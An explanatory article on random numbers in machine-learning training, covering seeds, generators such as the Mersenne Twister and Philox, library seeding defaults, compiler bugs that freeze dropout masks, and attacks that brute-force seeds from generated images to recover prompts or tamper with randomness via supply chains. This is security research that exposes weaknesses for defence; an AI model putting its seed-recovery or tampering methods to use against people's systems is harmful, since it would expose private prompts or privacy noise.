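# Randomness as a security-critical input to machine learning: how compilers, cloud machines and attackers can corrupt it, and what that does to training

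## What does a training run need random numbers for, and where do they come from?

Machine learning fits software to examples instead of having programmers write out its rules. Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, sometimes billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the examples well. Training uses random numbers at almost every stage. They set the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, and many methods add new randomness at each step.

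The developer who launches a training run rarely generates its random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) point out in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that this is left to the compiler, the cloud provider or another part of the toolchain, and that few people have asked what vulnerabilities weak randomness would create. Anyone who can predict or choose the numbers may gain some control over the model without touching its data or code.

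### The random choices, in order

A run begins by shuffling the examples and splitting the list into a training set and a held-out test set. Every order has to be equally likely. Otherwise, one kind of example may end up mostly in one set, and the test score will be a poor measure of the model's performance.

Next come the starting weights. They must differ from one another, for a reason that takes a little calculus. Consider two units in the same layer, both reading the input x. Each multiplies x by its incoming weights w, applies a fixed function σ, and passes the result to the output through an outgoing weight v. Training moves every weight against its gradient, the slope of the error as that weight changes. For the incoming weights of the first unit the gradient is

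δ · v₁ · σ′(w₁·x) · x

where δ is the error signal coming back from the output. For the second unit it is the same expression with v₂ and w₂. If the two units start with equal weights, their gradients are equal, they take the same step, and they are still equal afterwards. A layer of 512 such units does the work of one. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, a study of randomness across machine learning software, list the result as "no learning". That is slightly too strong for most constants, since the network can still fit whatever one unit per layer can fit. It is right for zero: with every weight at zero, and a σ that maps zero to zero, all the gradients vanish and no weight moves.

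Random initial weights make the units differ, but the size of the weights matters too. Kaiming initialisation, a common method, draws each weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the unit. Units with more inputs therefore tend to get smaller weights, which keeps signals from exploding or dying out as they pass through many layers.

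The program then feeds the training examples to the network in small batches and updates the weights after each batch. The gradient from a batch estimates the gradient over the whole dataset, and this estimate is unbiased only if the examples in each batch are chosen at random. Training programs therefore shuffle the examples, and most reshuffle them on every pass through the data.

The random numbers a run needs depend on the model. Image classifiers often train on pictures that the program has randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured (data augmentation). Many networks use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The language-model runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used neither. Their only random inputs were the initial weights and the data order, each with its own seed. The image-generating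 models in *The FID Lottery* (2026) used three separate random number generators, for the initial weights, the data order and the Gaussian noise that such a model learns to turn into pictures. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of the run-to-run spread in image quality, compared with 67% for varying only the initial weights and 51% for varying only the data order.

Separate generators are easy to mishandle. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that process images, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but was never passed to the component that shuffled the data. All three runs in each group therefore used the training data in the same order, so the reported spread between them reflected less randomness than a reader would assume. The paper discloses this problem, which readers could not have detected from an accuracy table.

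In the remaining uses, the noise itself provides the protection. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a result can reveal about any one person's data, usually by adding random noise. In training, this method is called DP-SGD, and the noise goes into the weight updates. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input to certify that small changes to the input cannot alter the answer. Generating the noise can require a lot of random data. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020), in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy*, estimated that the US Census Bureau would need about 90 terabytes of random bytes to protect the tables of the 2020 census, whose underlying data fit in a few tens of gigabytes.

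### Generators, seeds and entropy

A training run gets that many random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator (from here on, a generator) rather than from physical events. A generator is a deterministic algorithm that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. The generator's state is its internal memory at a given moment, which determines all its later output. For the Mersenne Twister, the default in Python's own random module, the state is 624 integers of 32 bits each plus a position. For Philox, which is common on graphics processors, the state is a key and a counter, which take up 24 bytes in the usual version.

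Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. The US standards institute NIST uses a cautious version called min-entropy, which *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) defines as −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. A 32-bit seed drawn evenly from all its possible values has 32 bits of min-entropy. A 32-bit seed that is 42 half of the time has one bit of min-entropy, however evenly its other values are spread, because an attacker who guesses 42 is right half of the time.

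A generator is cryptographically secure if no feasible computation can predict its output, or distinguish it from true randomness, without the seed. The Mersenne Twister is not secure, because an observer who sees 624 consecutive raw outputs can work out its state and predict every later output. Philox resembles a cipher, but Dahiya and colleagues note that its designers deliberately weakened the cipher for speed. Neither weakness matters in ordinary training, which needs numbers without harmful patterns and has no opponent trying to guess them.

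The seed also limits how many different initialisations a given program can produce. A 32-bit seed allows at most 2³² = 4,294,967,296, whatever the model's size. A model with one billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 conceivable starting points, and the seed can reach only about four billion of them. The Mersenne Twister's large state doesn't raise this limit, because a fixed procedure fills all 624 integers from the same 32 bits. The limit hardly matters for training, since nobody will use four billion initialisations, but it matters a great deal for secrecy, because a program that tests a million seeds a second can try them all in 72 minutes. The program can rule out a wrong seed by computing only the first few numbers it generates.

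### One number, from the chip to a weight

On a Linux machine, random numbers start with physical events. Modern processors contain a circuit that turns small electrical fluctuations into random bits, which software reads with the RDSEED instruction on Intel and AMD chips. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, hashes these bits into a pool together with the timing of device signals and disk accesses and any seed that the bootloader supplies. Once the kernel has counted 256 bits of entropy, it uses the hash as the key of a stream cipher, which generates as many random bytes as programs request. Programs can read these bytes from a special file, /dev/urandom.

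The chip maker controls the first link, but hashing limits what a dishonest maker could do. Donenfeld, who maintains this code, explains in *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18* (2022) that RDSEED is now only one of several hashed inputs, so a rigged chip could not cancel out the others without breaking the hash function. The chip could still return a sequence that its maker knows in advance, so the kernel has a switch for whether the chip's bits count towards the 256. In the current source code the switch is on by default. Early in boot the kernel requests up to 512 bits from the chip, so with the switch on, the chip alone can push the count past 256 before any disk or device has contributed a counted bit. The Census Bureau faced the same problem as a buyer. Garfinkel and Leclerc wanted to rely on trusted hardware, but their outside reviewers were uneasy about hardware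 alone, and the plan they settled on mixed RDSEED with /dev/urandom.

Chips also fail by accident. AMD has acknowledged a high-severity flaw in the RDSEED instruction on its Zen 5 processors. According to Linux Journal's *AMD Confirms Zen 5 RNG Flaw*, the instruction could return zero far more often than it would by chance while still signalling success, so software had no indication that it should retry.

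On a rented machine, the cloud provider supplies the virtual hardware between the chip and the operating system, and can save the machine's memory as a snapshot. The most obvious hazard, which Donenfeld describes, is that two machines started from the same snapshot hold the same pool and key, so they produce the same "random" numbers until new input enters the pool.

Next the machine learning library takes a seed, either from the operating system or from the user, and runs its own generator, usually a fast one that is not cryptographically secure. Prabhu and colleagues traced the randomness in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, back through a compiler called XLA, a further support library and the C++ standard library to /dev/urandom. A compiler translates the developer's program into efficient machine operations, so it can affect when the program draws a random number and whether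 it draws a new one at all. Each component has its own maintainers, and a developer who wanted to check the randomness would have to read the code for all the components.

The rest of the journey is arithmetic, and it is easiest to follow with a known seed. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, published outputs of the original Mersenne Twister for the seed 42. Its first two raw integers are 1,608,637,542 and 3,421,126,067. Dividing each by 2³² gives two values spread evenly between 0 and 1:

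u₀ ≈ 0.37454 and u₁ ≈ 0.79654

Initial weights usually need a Gaussian value instead. The Box-Muller transform makes two of them from two uniform values. It picks a point in the plane, using u₀ for the distance from the centre and u₁ for the direction, and the two coordinates of that point are independent Gaussian values. The first coordinate is

z₀ = √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁)

−2 ln 0.37454 is about 1.964, and its square root is about 1.401. The angle 2π × 0.79654 is about 5.005 radians, and its cosine is about 0.288. Multiplying the square root by the cosine gives about 0.404. (Using the sine instead gives the second value, about −1.342.) For a unit with 512 inputs, Kaiming initialisation uses a standard deviation of √(2/512) = 0.0625, so the weight is 0.404 × 0.0625, or about 0.025.

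A real library may well turn the same seed into a different weight. Many libraries replace Box-Muller with the ziggurat method, which uses some of the raw bits to choose a slice of the bell curve and one to choose the sign. Libraries also differ in how they first convert the raw bits to a fraction. For the seed 42, Bertrand and colleagues got 0.37454 from NumPy, a numerical library for Python, and 0.88227 from PyTorch, the machine learning library, although both were running the Mersenne Twister. For these fractions, the arithmetic suggests a difference in conversion rather than the flaw in PyTorch's implementation that they blamed. Dividing the lowest 24 bits of 1,608,637,542 by 2²⁴ gives 0.88227, and PyTorch's next two values fit the same rule. Users could not learn of this difference from the documentation of the seed.

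### Distribution, secrecy and integrity

For security, it helps to separate three properties of good random numbers. They must have the right distribution. For example, dropout at a rate of 10% should switch off about 10% of the units, with no pattern. They may also have to be unpredictable to outsiders, which amounts to keeping the seed or the output secret. Finally, they need integrity, meaning that nobody chose them to get a particular result.

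Random numbers can meet one requirement without meeting the others. In 1955 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a book of a million random digits, after correcting a bias in the machine that produced them. The digits are suitable for statistics but, as Garfinkel and Leclerc observe, useless for privacy because anyone can own a copy. A sequence can also look normal and be unpredictable to outsiders even though someone chose it. For example, an insider could try ten thousand seeds and secretly keep the one whose batch order best serves a hidden purpose. A cryptographically secure generator would not prevent this, because it protects only against people who neither know nor choose the seed.

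| Use | Distribution needed | Integrity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data split | Every order equally likely | Yes | Rarely |
| Initial weights | Distinct values of the right size | Yes | Rarely |
| Batch order | Every order equally likely | Yes | Only in differentially private training |
| Augmentation, dropout | Independent draws at the set rates | Yes | Rarely |
| Randomised smoothing | Gaussian | Yes | If an attacker can pick inputs after learning the noise |
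| Privacy noise | Gaussian or Laplace (a more sharply peaked curve) | Yes | Yes |

Privacy noise must stay secret because anyone who can recompute it can remove it. If the true count in a table is 112 and the noise is −3, the published figure is 109, and anyone who can recompute the −3 can subtract it from 109 to get the true count. The same applies to noisy weight updates. The noise must stay secret even after training ends, for as long as anyone has a copy of the published result.

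Prabhu and colleagues warn that a known seed reveals the initial weights, the batch order and the dropout masks, and they connect this to attacks on all three. But the attacks they cite work by changing those choices, and knowing the batch order doesn't let an attacker change it. That knowledge could still help an attacker who has some other access, such as being able to add examples to the dataset, because they would know when the model will train on those examples. The exception in the table comes from DP-SGD, whose privacy guarantee depends on outsiders not knowing which people's records went into which batch.

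### Why developers fix their seeds

Keeping the seed secret conflicts with good engineering practice, because developers often fix it at a known value, frequently 0 or 42, so that they can repeat a run. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a network that reaches 91 to 94% accuracy on most runs and 74% on one. The cause might be an unlucky shuffle, bad starting weights or dropout, and to find out which, a developer has to replay the run while varying one of these at a time. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page of the library's documentation, recommends fixed seeds for this kind of work and shows how to set them separately for Python, NumPy and PyTorch. It also warns that identical seeds may give different results on a CPU and a GPU.

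A fixed seed usually sits in the code or a settings file, and researchers publish both so that others can check their work. This does little harm if the seed determines only the initial weights and ordinary batch order, but if it also determines the privacy noise, any reader can reproduce that noise. A program can keep the noise secret and the rest reproducible by using separate generators, with a fixed public seed for the ordinary choices and a fresh secret seed for the noise. A developer who sets a single seed for everything doesn't get this separation. Publishing the seed also helps with integrity, because anyone with the same software can rerun the generator and confirm that the batch order came from that seed, though they can't tell how many other seeds someone tried first.

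## How do machine learning libraries choose their seeds, and can an outsider guess them?

When a developer doesn't set a seed, the library must supply one. Prabhu and colleagues read the code of the main machine learning libraries to learn where each gets its seed and which generator it uses. The table gives their findings for general-purpose libraries, with corrections and details from current code and documentation. Besides PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy, it lists JAX, Google's library for fast numerical computing; Keras, a simpler interface that runs on top of TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch; and scikit-learn, a collection of standard statistical methods built on NumPy.

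| Library | Default generator | Seed when the developer sets none |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch on the processor | Mersenne Twister | 64 bits from the operating system; the clock on Windows |
| PyTorch on the graphics card | Philox | 53 bits from the operating system |
| TensorFlow | Philox | From the operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None: the developer must supply one |
| Keras 3 | That of the library underneath | A random number (the survey reports a fixed string) |
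| TensorFlow's own Keras | TensorFlow's | A random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000,000 |
| NumPy | PCG64 | 128 bits from the operating system |
| scikit-learn | NumPy's | NumPy's |

None of these libraries includes a cryptographically secure generator. PyTorch (2020) announced a separate extension, torchcsprng, that provides one, but Prabhu and colleagues had to build it from source to make it work with a current version of PyTorch.

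### Where the default seeds come from

In PyTorch 2.6, the code in *GeneratorImpl.cpp* chooses a seed according to the hardware and operating system. On Linux, it seeds the processor's generator with 64 bits from /dev/urandom. On Windows, it uses the current time, which an outsider may be able to estimate. Prabhu and colleagues write in one place that this affects only 32-bit Windows, but the code checks for a marker that is also set on 64-bit Windows. For NVIDIA graphics cards, PyTorch joins two 32-bit random values and keeps 53 bits, so that the seed fits exactly into a standard floating-point number. In a comment above the seeding function, the developers describe its behaviour as "probably not the right thing to do, even though our tests pass".

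The survey's most alarming entry lists Keras' default seed as the fixed text "global_seed", which would give every user who kept the default the same random numbers. Current versions don't appear to work that way. According to the documentation page *SeedGenerator class*, a Keras function without a seed uses a shared internal seed generator. In *Negative seed values are being generated*, a Keras user, daehyun99, stepped through the code to find an unrelated bug and saw that this generator starts from a random number. Keras' main seeding function also accepts only integers, so it would reject the text. The string may be the name under which Keras stores a setting.

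JAX has no default seed and requires a program to supply one, a 32-bit or 64-bit integer, whenever it creates a generator key. According to an older page of the documentation, JAX uses the bits of the seed directly as the key and pads a 32-bit seed with zeros, so a seed of 0 produces a key made entirely of zeros. Requiring a seed makes runs easy to repeat, but Prabhu and colleagues object that it leaves security to users who may know little about it. An outsider can often guess a JAX program's seed by trying 0 and 42.

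NumPy's 128-bit default is the largest in the table, but programs can easily end up using fewer bits. The older NumPy seeding function accepts only numbers below 2³², according to a comment in the code of Ray, a library for distributed computing. PyTorch's recommended sample code for seeding data-loading processes cuts the seed to 32 bits before passing it to NumPy.

### Why the usual generators do not hide their state

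The Mersenne Twister makes each new 32-bit word of its state from three old ones:

x₍ₖ₊₆₂₄₎ = x₍ₖ₊₃₉₇₎ ⊕ T(top bit of xₖ, lower 31 bits of x₍ₖ₊₁₎)

The sign ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T joins the two pieces into one word, shifts it right by one bit and, if the bit shifted out is 1, XORs the result with a constant. The generator scrambles each word y in four steps before outputting it. The last step replaces y with y ⊕ (y ≫ 18), where ≫ 18 means a right shift by 18 bits.

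An observer can undo this. The shift fills the top 18 places with zeros, so the top 18 bits of y don't change. The bottom 14 bits are XORed with the top 14, which the observer can see, and XORing them with the same bits again restores the originals. The same method reverses the other three steps. Each output gives the observer one word of the state, so 624 consecutive outputs are enough to predict the rest.

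Training software rarely shows anyone its generator's raw outputs, but hiding part of each output gives little protection. The generator's state has 19,937 bits, and because the generator uses only shifts, fixed masks and XORs, each visible output bit gives one linear equation in those unknown bits. PyTorch keeps 24 bits when it turns a raw integer into a fraction, so to recover the state an observer needs at least 831 fractions, instead of 624 raw outputs, and a computer that can solve a large system of equations.

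Philox is a counter-based generator, which produces each block of output by scrambling its counter with its key. PyTorch's version, Philox4x32-10, has a key of two 32-bit words (k₀, k₁) and a counter of four (c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃). One round of scrambling multiplies c₀ and c₂ by fixed constants M₀ and M₁, splits each 64-bit product into a high half and a low half, and puts these four words in place of the old ones:

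hi(M₁c₂) ⊕ c₁ ⊕ k₀,  lo(M₁c₂),  hi(M₀c₀) ⊕ c₃ ⊕ k₁,  lo(M₀c₀)

The generator does this ten times, making a small fixed change to the key between rounds, and outputs the four final words. Then it adds one to the counter.

This suits graphics cards, which run thousands of threads (parallel strands of a program) at once. PyTorch's *Generator* documents an arrangement in which the seed is the key, half of the counter records the position in the sequence, and the other half holds the thread's number. Each thread can therefore compute its own numbers without waiting for the others. Anyone who knows the seed can also compute the millionth number without computing those before it.

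The algebra that reverses the Mersenne Twister does not work on Philox, because Philox's scrambling depends on a key that the observer doesn't have. But Philox uses a deliberately weakened cipher, and its counter normally starts at zero, so the only secret is a key of at most 64 bits. ThreeFry has the same key-and-counter design but uses additions and bit rotations instead of Philox's multiplications. PCG64 updates a 128-bit state with one multiplication and one addition, then scrambles it into a 64-bit output. It comes with no guarantee of cryptographic security either.

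The Linux kernel uses the ChaCha20 cipher, which has a 256-bit key and enough rounds that nobody knows a practical way to find the key from the output. The kernel also replaces the key after use, so an attacker who copies the generator's memory cannot work out the numbers it produced earlier. PyTorch's generators lack these protections because they are designed for reproducibility, which is why a program can read the seed, or save the whole state and restore it later. Many training programs save the state with the model's weights so that they can resume after a crash, and if the generator is Philox, the saved file contains the seed.

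### Recovering a seed from a picture

An attacker who can't calculate the seed can still try every possible one, if there are few enough and a test can identify the right one. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) did this to diffusion models in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*. These models make a picture by starting from Gaussian noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written description called the prompt. Good prompts have market value, and the researchers wanted to recover a secret prompt from a published picture.

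An attacker can test a guessed prompt by generating a picture from it and measuring how far that picture is from the target, but this works badly if the starting noise is wrong. In 1,000 comparisons, changing the seed moved the picture about four times as far as changing one stylistic phrase in the prompt (a median distance of about 1 against 0.25, in the model's compressed version of the image). The attacker needs the exact seed, because getting close to the right noise did not help much. The phrases mattered more than the noise only when the mean squared error of the reconstructed noise was below about 0.1. The best numerical reconstruction reached 1.00, and a random seed gives 2.00.

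Their tool, SeedSnitch, finds it without generating any pictures. It uses the model's own encoder to compress the target picture into a list of n numbers, z. For each candidate seed s, it computes the starting noise εₛ, a list of the same length, and measures the distance

D(s) = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − εₛ,ᵢ)²

The seed with the smallest distance wins. Multiplying out the square shows why such a simple test can work:

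D(s) = mean(z²) + mean(εₛ²) − 2 · mean(z · εₛ)

The average of z² is the same for every candidate, and the average of εₛ² is always close to 1 because the noise is Gaussian, so only the average of the products z · εₛ separates the candidates. The products cancel out for a wrong seed, because z and εₛ are unrelated, but not for the right one, because the finished picture still carries a trace of its starting noise.

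Mächtle and colleagues found two weaknesses in popular image-generation programs. Some programs drew the seed from a very small range. The reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, chose from only 100,000 values, or 16.6 bits. Others allowed large seeds but generated the noise on the CPU with PyTorch's Mersenne Twister, which uses only the lowest 32 bits of any seed. These included ComfyUI, InvokeAI, the macOS version of AUTOMATIC1111, and some configurations of Hugging Face's Diffusers library.

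The researchers tested the small range on 1,000 pictures of their own, and SeedSnitch found the right seed every time, in an average of 85 seconds. They then tested it on 895 pictures that users had posted on the sharing site CivitAI with their seeds attached. The tool had to pick the true seed out of a pool with 100,000 random wrong ones, and did so for 95% of the pictures. The failures may be pictures that users had edited, or ones whose noise came from a different generator.

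For the full 32-bit search they took 50 CivitAI pictures that they already knew to have processor-generated noise, ignored the attached seeds, and searched all 4.3 billion possibilities. Comparing whole noise lists would have been slow, so they searched in two stages:

- In the first stage the program compared only the first 8,192 numbers of each list, an eighth of the total for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.
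- In the second it took the 8,192 best candidates and compared them again on 32,768 numbers, which was enough to identify the right one.

The search recovered all 50 seeds and took about 140 minutes per picture on two server processors. With only 50 pictures, the true success rate could still be about 94%. The paper's abstract combines the two CivitAI experiments when it reports that the tool can recover about 95% of seeds in 140 minutes each. The 95% comes from the easier test with 100,000 wrong seeds, and the 140 minutes from the 50 preselected pictures.

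Once the seed was known, a second program, PromptPirate, searched for the prompt by repeatedly recombining stylistic phrases and keeping the best combinations, which took about an hour per picture. Its prompts reproduced the look of the target better than those from three earlier methods, although one of those methods came closer to the original wording. It is less clear how much the seed contributed. When Mächtle and colleagues reran 50 cases with a wrong seed, the scores fell by only 5% on average, which only weakly supports their claim that the right seed is essential.

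The researchers reported the weaknesses to the developers. Hugging Face acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change, the developers of Easy Diffusion discussed it with the researchers, and the other projects had not replied by publication. As a remedy, the researchers propose a ChaCha20 generator with a 256-bit seed. It produces the noise about eight times more slowly, but the noise accounts for less than 0.04% of the time needed to generate a picture.

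### A 64-bit seed with 32 useful bits

According to the survey, PyTorch's default seed on Linux comes from /dev/urandom, which is a sound source. The library reads 64 unpredictable bits but uses only the lowest 32 to fill the Mersenne Twister's starting state. The seeds 42 and 4,294,967,338 (2³² + 42) therefore produce exactly the same numbers. This explains how Mächtle and colleagues could recover PyTorch seeds in a little over two hours despite the sound source. The generator's documentation lists 64-bit seeds as valid but omits this limitation.

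The study's own figures show how much the lost bits matter. A search of 2³² seeds in 140 minutes, or 8,400 seconds, tests

4,294,967,296 / 8,400 ≈ 511,000 seeds a second

At that rate the search times are as follows.

| Possible seeds | Where this applies | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 reference program | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 billion | Default of TensorFlow's own Keras | 33 minutes |
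| 2³² | PyTorch on the processor | 140 minutes |
| 2⁵³ | PyTorch's default on the graphics card | About 560 years |
| 2⁶⁴ | A full 64-bit seed | About 1.1 million years |

The times for other generators are only rough, since some run faster than the Mersenne Twister. An attacker with a thousand machines could finish the 53-bit search in about seven months, so the default on the graphics card is out of reach for a hobbyist but perhaps not for a government. The full 64-bit search would still take those machines more than a thousand years.

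All these times assume that every seed is equally likely, but people don't choose seeds uniformly. Among the CivitAI pictures, Mächtle and colleagues found a separate cluster of seeds below 512, which they attribute to users typing in a number by hand. An attacker would try these seeds first, which would take a fraction of a second however large a seed the generator accepts.

### What would have to hold for a training run

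Mächtle and colleagues recovered seeds from images that trained models had generated, but did not try to recover the seed of a training run. Three conditions would also have to hold for that to work.

The attacker would need to know the software and its settings, because the same seed gives different numbers in different libraries and a program may draw other random numbers before the ones the attacker wants. Mächtle and colleagues assume this knowledge for image generation, where a few popular models produce most pictures. For training, the assumption is realistic when the developer publishes the code and much less so for a company's private system.

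The random numbers would also have to come from a small set of possible seeds. In PyTorch this is true of numbers drawn on the CPU, which often include those used for the initial weights and the order of the data. Dropout on a GPU uses Philox and the larger seed, but the usual seeding command gives both generators the same number. If that number is below 2³², recovering it from the CPU generator also reveals the GPU generator's seed. Keras has a similar command that passes one integer to Python, NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, so recovering the seed from the weakest of the four generators can reveal the seed of the others.

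Finally, the attacker needs a quick way to check each guess. SeedSnitch computes some noise and compares it with a picture. If an attacker can see only a trained model's answers, checking one seed could mean repeating the whole training run, and doing that four billion times is impossible. Published weights are more promising. A copy of the model from early in training still resembles its initial weights, so a program could compute the initial weights for each seed and look for the best match, much as SeedSnitch does with noise.

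Recovering the seed from a fully trained model is harder, but may still be possible. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay setting of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the initial values shrink to e⁻³, or about 5% of their original size. If the final weights are about as large as the initial ones, their correlation with the initial weights from the right seed is roughly 0.05. Chance correlations over n weights are typically about 1/√n, and the largest among four billion wrong seeds would be about six times that. On these assumptions, a few tens of thousands of weights would be enough to identify the right seed. This is a theoretical estimate, and longer training or stronger decay would remove the remaining correlation.

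### Three points of attack

Prabhu and colleagues group attacks on a model's randomness by whether they target the source of the seed, a dependency (a smaller library that the main one relies on), or the machine learning framework itself, such as PyTorch. For each target, they separate existing weaknesses from deliberate tampering, which they treat as a supply-chain attack, meaning that someone alters a component before the victim obtains it.

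| Target | Existing weakness | Deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Seed source | A constant seed, one from the clock, one from a narrow range, or one left to the user | Change the seed, for instance by interfering with the call to /dev/urandom |
| Dependency | An insecure seed or generator in the smaller library | Supply an altered version that controls the seed and the generator |
| Framework | An insecure seed or generator in the framework | Change the seed, the generator, or the functions that use the random numbers |

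An attacker who exploits an existing weakness needs only knowledge and computing time. Mächtle and colleagues, for example, did not change anyone's software. The 32-bit cut was already in the PyTorch framework, and the range of 100,000 was in an application built on it. This kind of attacker can usually learn the random numbers but not choose them, which threatens secrets such as a prompt or the noise that protects privacy. An attacker who tampers needs a way into the victim's software, but can then decide what the numbers will be.

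Prabhu and colleagues consider attacks on the framework the most powerful of the tampering attacks and the easiest to notice. Someone who can rewrite the dropout function can choose which units to switch off without touching the generator, but anyone who reads that function can see the change. An altered dependency leaves the framework's code and the developer's own code unchanged, so the developer would have to inspect a library they may not know they are using.

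## How can a compiler break the random numbers in a model?

A good seed doesn't help if the program stops drawing new numbers from it. This rarely happens in ordinary PyTorch, because the Python interpreter runs the program one operation at a time. Each time the program reaches a dropout layer, it requests random numbers and the generator updates its state, so the next request gets different ones. But running every operation separately through Python is slow, so many developers compile the whole model, using torch.compile in PyTorch, tf.function in TensorFlow, or XLA in JAX. PyTorch and TensorFlow can also use XLA.

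A faulty compiler can make a program repeat old random numbers or skip the command that sets the seed. Even a compiler that works as intended may change the numbers that a seed produces. In most cases the program keeps running and shows no error.

### Tracing, step by step

These compilers learn what a program does by running it once and recording the operations, which is called tracing. The details differ, but the usual sequence is:

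1. On the first call, the compiler runs the Python function with placeholders instead of real arrays. A placeholder has a shape and a number type but no values.
2. Every operation on a placeholder adds an entry to a record called the graph, such as "multiply the input by the weights".
3. The compiler simplifies the graph, merges operations and translates the result into machine code.
4. It stores this code together with guards, which are the conditions for reusing it (for example, that the input has 64 rows).
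5. On later calls it checks the guards and, if they hold, runs the stored code without running the Python function again.

TensorFlow's tf.function gets its speed by skipping tracing, and arguments of a new type trigger a new trace (*Better performance with tf.function*). PyTorch's torch.compile can hold several compiled versions of the same code and searches them for one whose guards pass (*Dynamo Isolate Recompiles for torch.compile*, 2026).

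A compiler can break a model's random numbers when a function gets them from outside the graph. Suppose a TensorFlow function uses NumPy to add noise to a 5 × 5 table. During tracing, NumPy returns 25 numbers, and the compiler stores them as constants. The compiled function then adds the same noise on every call, instead of drawing new noise as the uncompiled function does. Calling TensorFlow's own random function avoids this, because the graph then contains the instruction to draw 25 numbers instead of the numbers themselves.

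The same mistake can occur with a library's own generator. A user of torchax, which runs PyTorch models through JAX, found that a compiled model with dropout used the same random value on every call, both on ordinary processors and on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. The first value had become part of the compiled program. The user warned that this would affect any model with dropout or random masking and might stop training from converging. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar public report about PyTorch, in which compiled calls to `shuffle` and `sample` kept returning the first call's result. A program that shuffled its training data this way would use the same order throughout.

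Freezing the seed has the same effect as freezing the random numbers themselves. The developer shunting314 (2022) described how PyTorch/XLA, which connects PyTorch to the XLA compiler, handles dropout. While tracing, it puts the current seed into the graph and updates the seed for the next request. This works if the program traces the graph again at every step. But shunting314's connection to torch.compile reused the traced graph, so it also had to supply a new seed on each call. Otherwise the graph would still draw random numbers, but they would be the same each time.

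Guards can fail too. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that adds one to a counter on each call and returns the next entry of a table. Six calls should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the guards didn't track the counter and the compiler reused outdated code. This bug did not involve random numbers, but many random number generators also keep their position in a counter. A compiler that missed updates to that counter would repeat random numbers in the same way.

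### Three steps with a frozen dropout mask

A small example shows what a frozen mask does to training. Take a layer of four units that each output 1 and feed a single prediction through the weights v₁ to v₄, all starting at 0.5. Dropout at a rate of 50% keeps each unit with probability one half and doubles the units it keeps, to make up for the missing ones. During training the prediction is therefore

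ŷ = 2(m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + m₄v₄)

where mᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps unit i and 0 if it drops it. Let the correct answer be 4, the error ½(ŷ − 4)² and the learning rate 0.05. Each step then adds 0.1 · mᵢ · (4 − ŷ) to the weight vᵢ.

| Step | Fresh mask | Weights afterwards | Frozen mask | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.600, 0.500, 0.600, 0.600 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.600, 0.500, 0.600, 0.600 |
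| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.600, 0.680, 0.780, 0.600 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.640, 0.500, 0.640, 0.640 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.624, 0.704, 0.780, 0.624 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.656, 0.500, 0.656, 0.656 |

With the frozen mask, the second weight never changes, because its unit is always off. Training still looks better than with fresh masks, because the predictions rise steadily towards 4 (3, 3.6, 3.84) instead of dropping at the second step (3, 2.2, 3.76).

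The damage appears after training, when the program turns dropout off and the prediction becomes the plain sum of the weights. The three weights that the frozen mask keeps approach 2/3 each, for a total of 2, and the untrained weight adds its original 0.5. The prediction therefore settles at 2.5, and longer training doesn't correct it. With fresh masks and small steps, the prediction approaches 3.2.

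The remaining gap between 3.2 and 4 comes from having so few units. For n units the formula is 4n/(n + 1), which is 3.99 for a layer of 512. A larger layer doesn't fix the problem with the frozen mask. If the mask keeps 256 of the 512 units, those contribute 2, and the other 256 add the sum of their initial weights. In effect, the developer has trained a smaller network and then attached untrained units to it. Other parts of a real network may partly correct the scale, but the developer could not detect the problem from the training error alone.

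The effect of frozen noise depends on where the noise is added. Suppose a unit computes w(x + ε) + b, where ε is noise on the input x and b is a constant that training can adjust. If ε never changes, training can cancel it by shifting b by −wε, so the noise no longer makes the model more robust. Frozen noise does more harm when it is added to the weight updates, as in DP-SGD. Over 10,000 steps, fresh draws partly cancel, so their sum is about 100 times the size of a typical draw (the square root of 10,000). A frozen draw sums to 10,000 times its size and keeps pushing the weights in the same direction.

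### Explicit keys and hidden state

These faults arise because a conventional generator has hidden state. A function can change that state without taking the generator as an input or returning it as an output, so the graph may not show the change.

In their design notes, the developers of JAX require that a program's random numbers stay the same wherever the programmer places the boundaries of compilation. They give the example of a function that adds the results of two others, both of which draw from one shared generator. Whichever runs first gets the first numbers, so a compiler that swapped the two functions or ran them in parallel would change the result, even though nothing else in the program links them.

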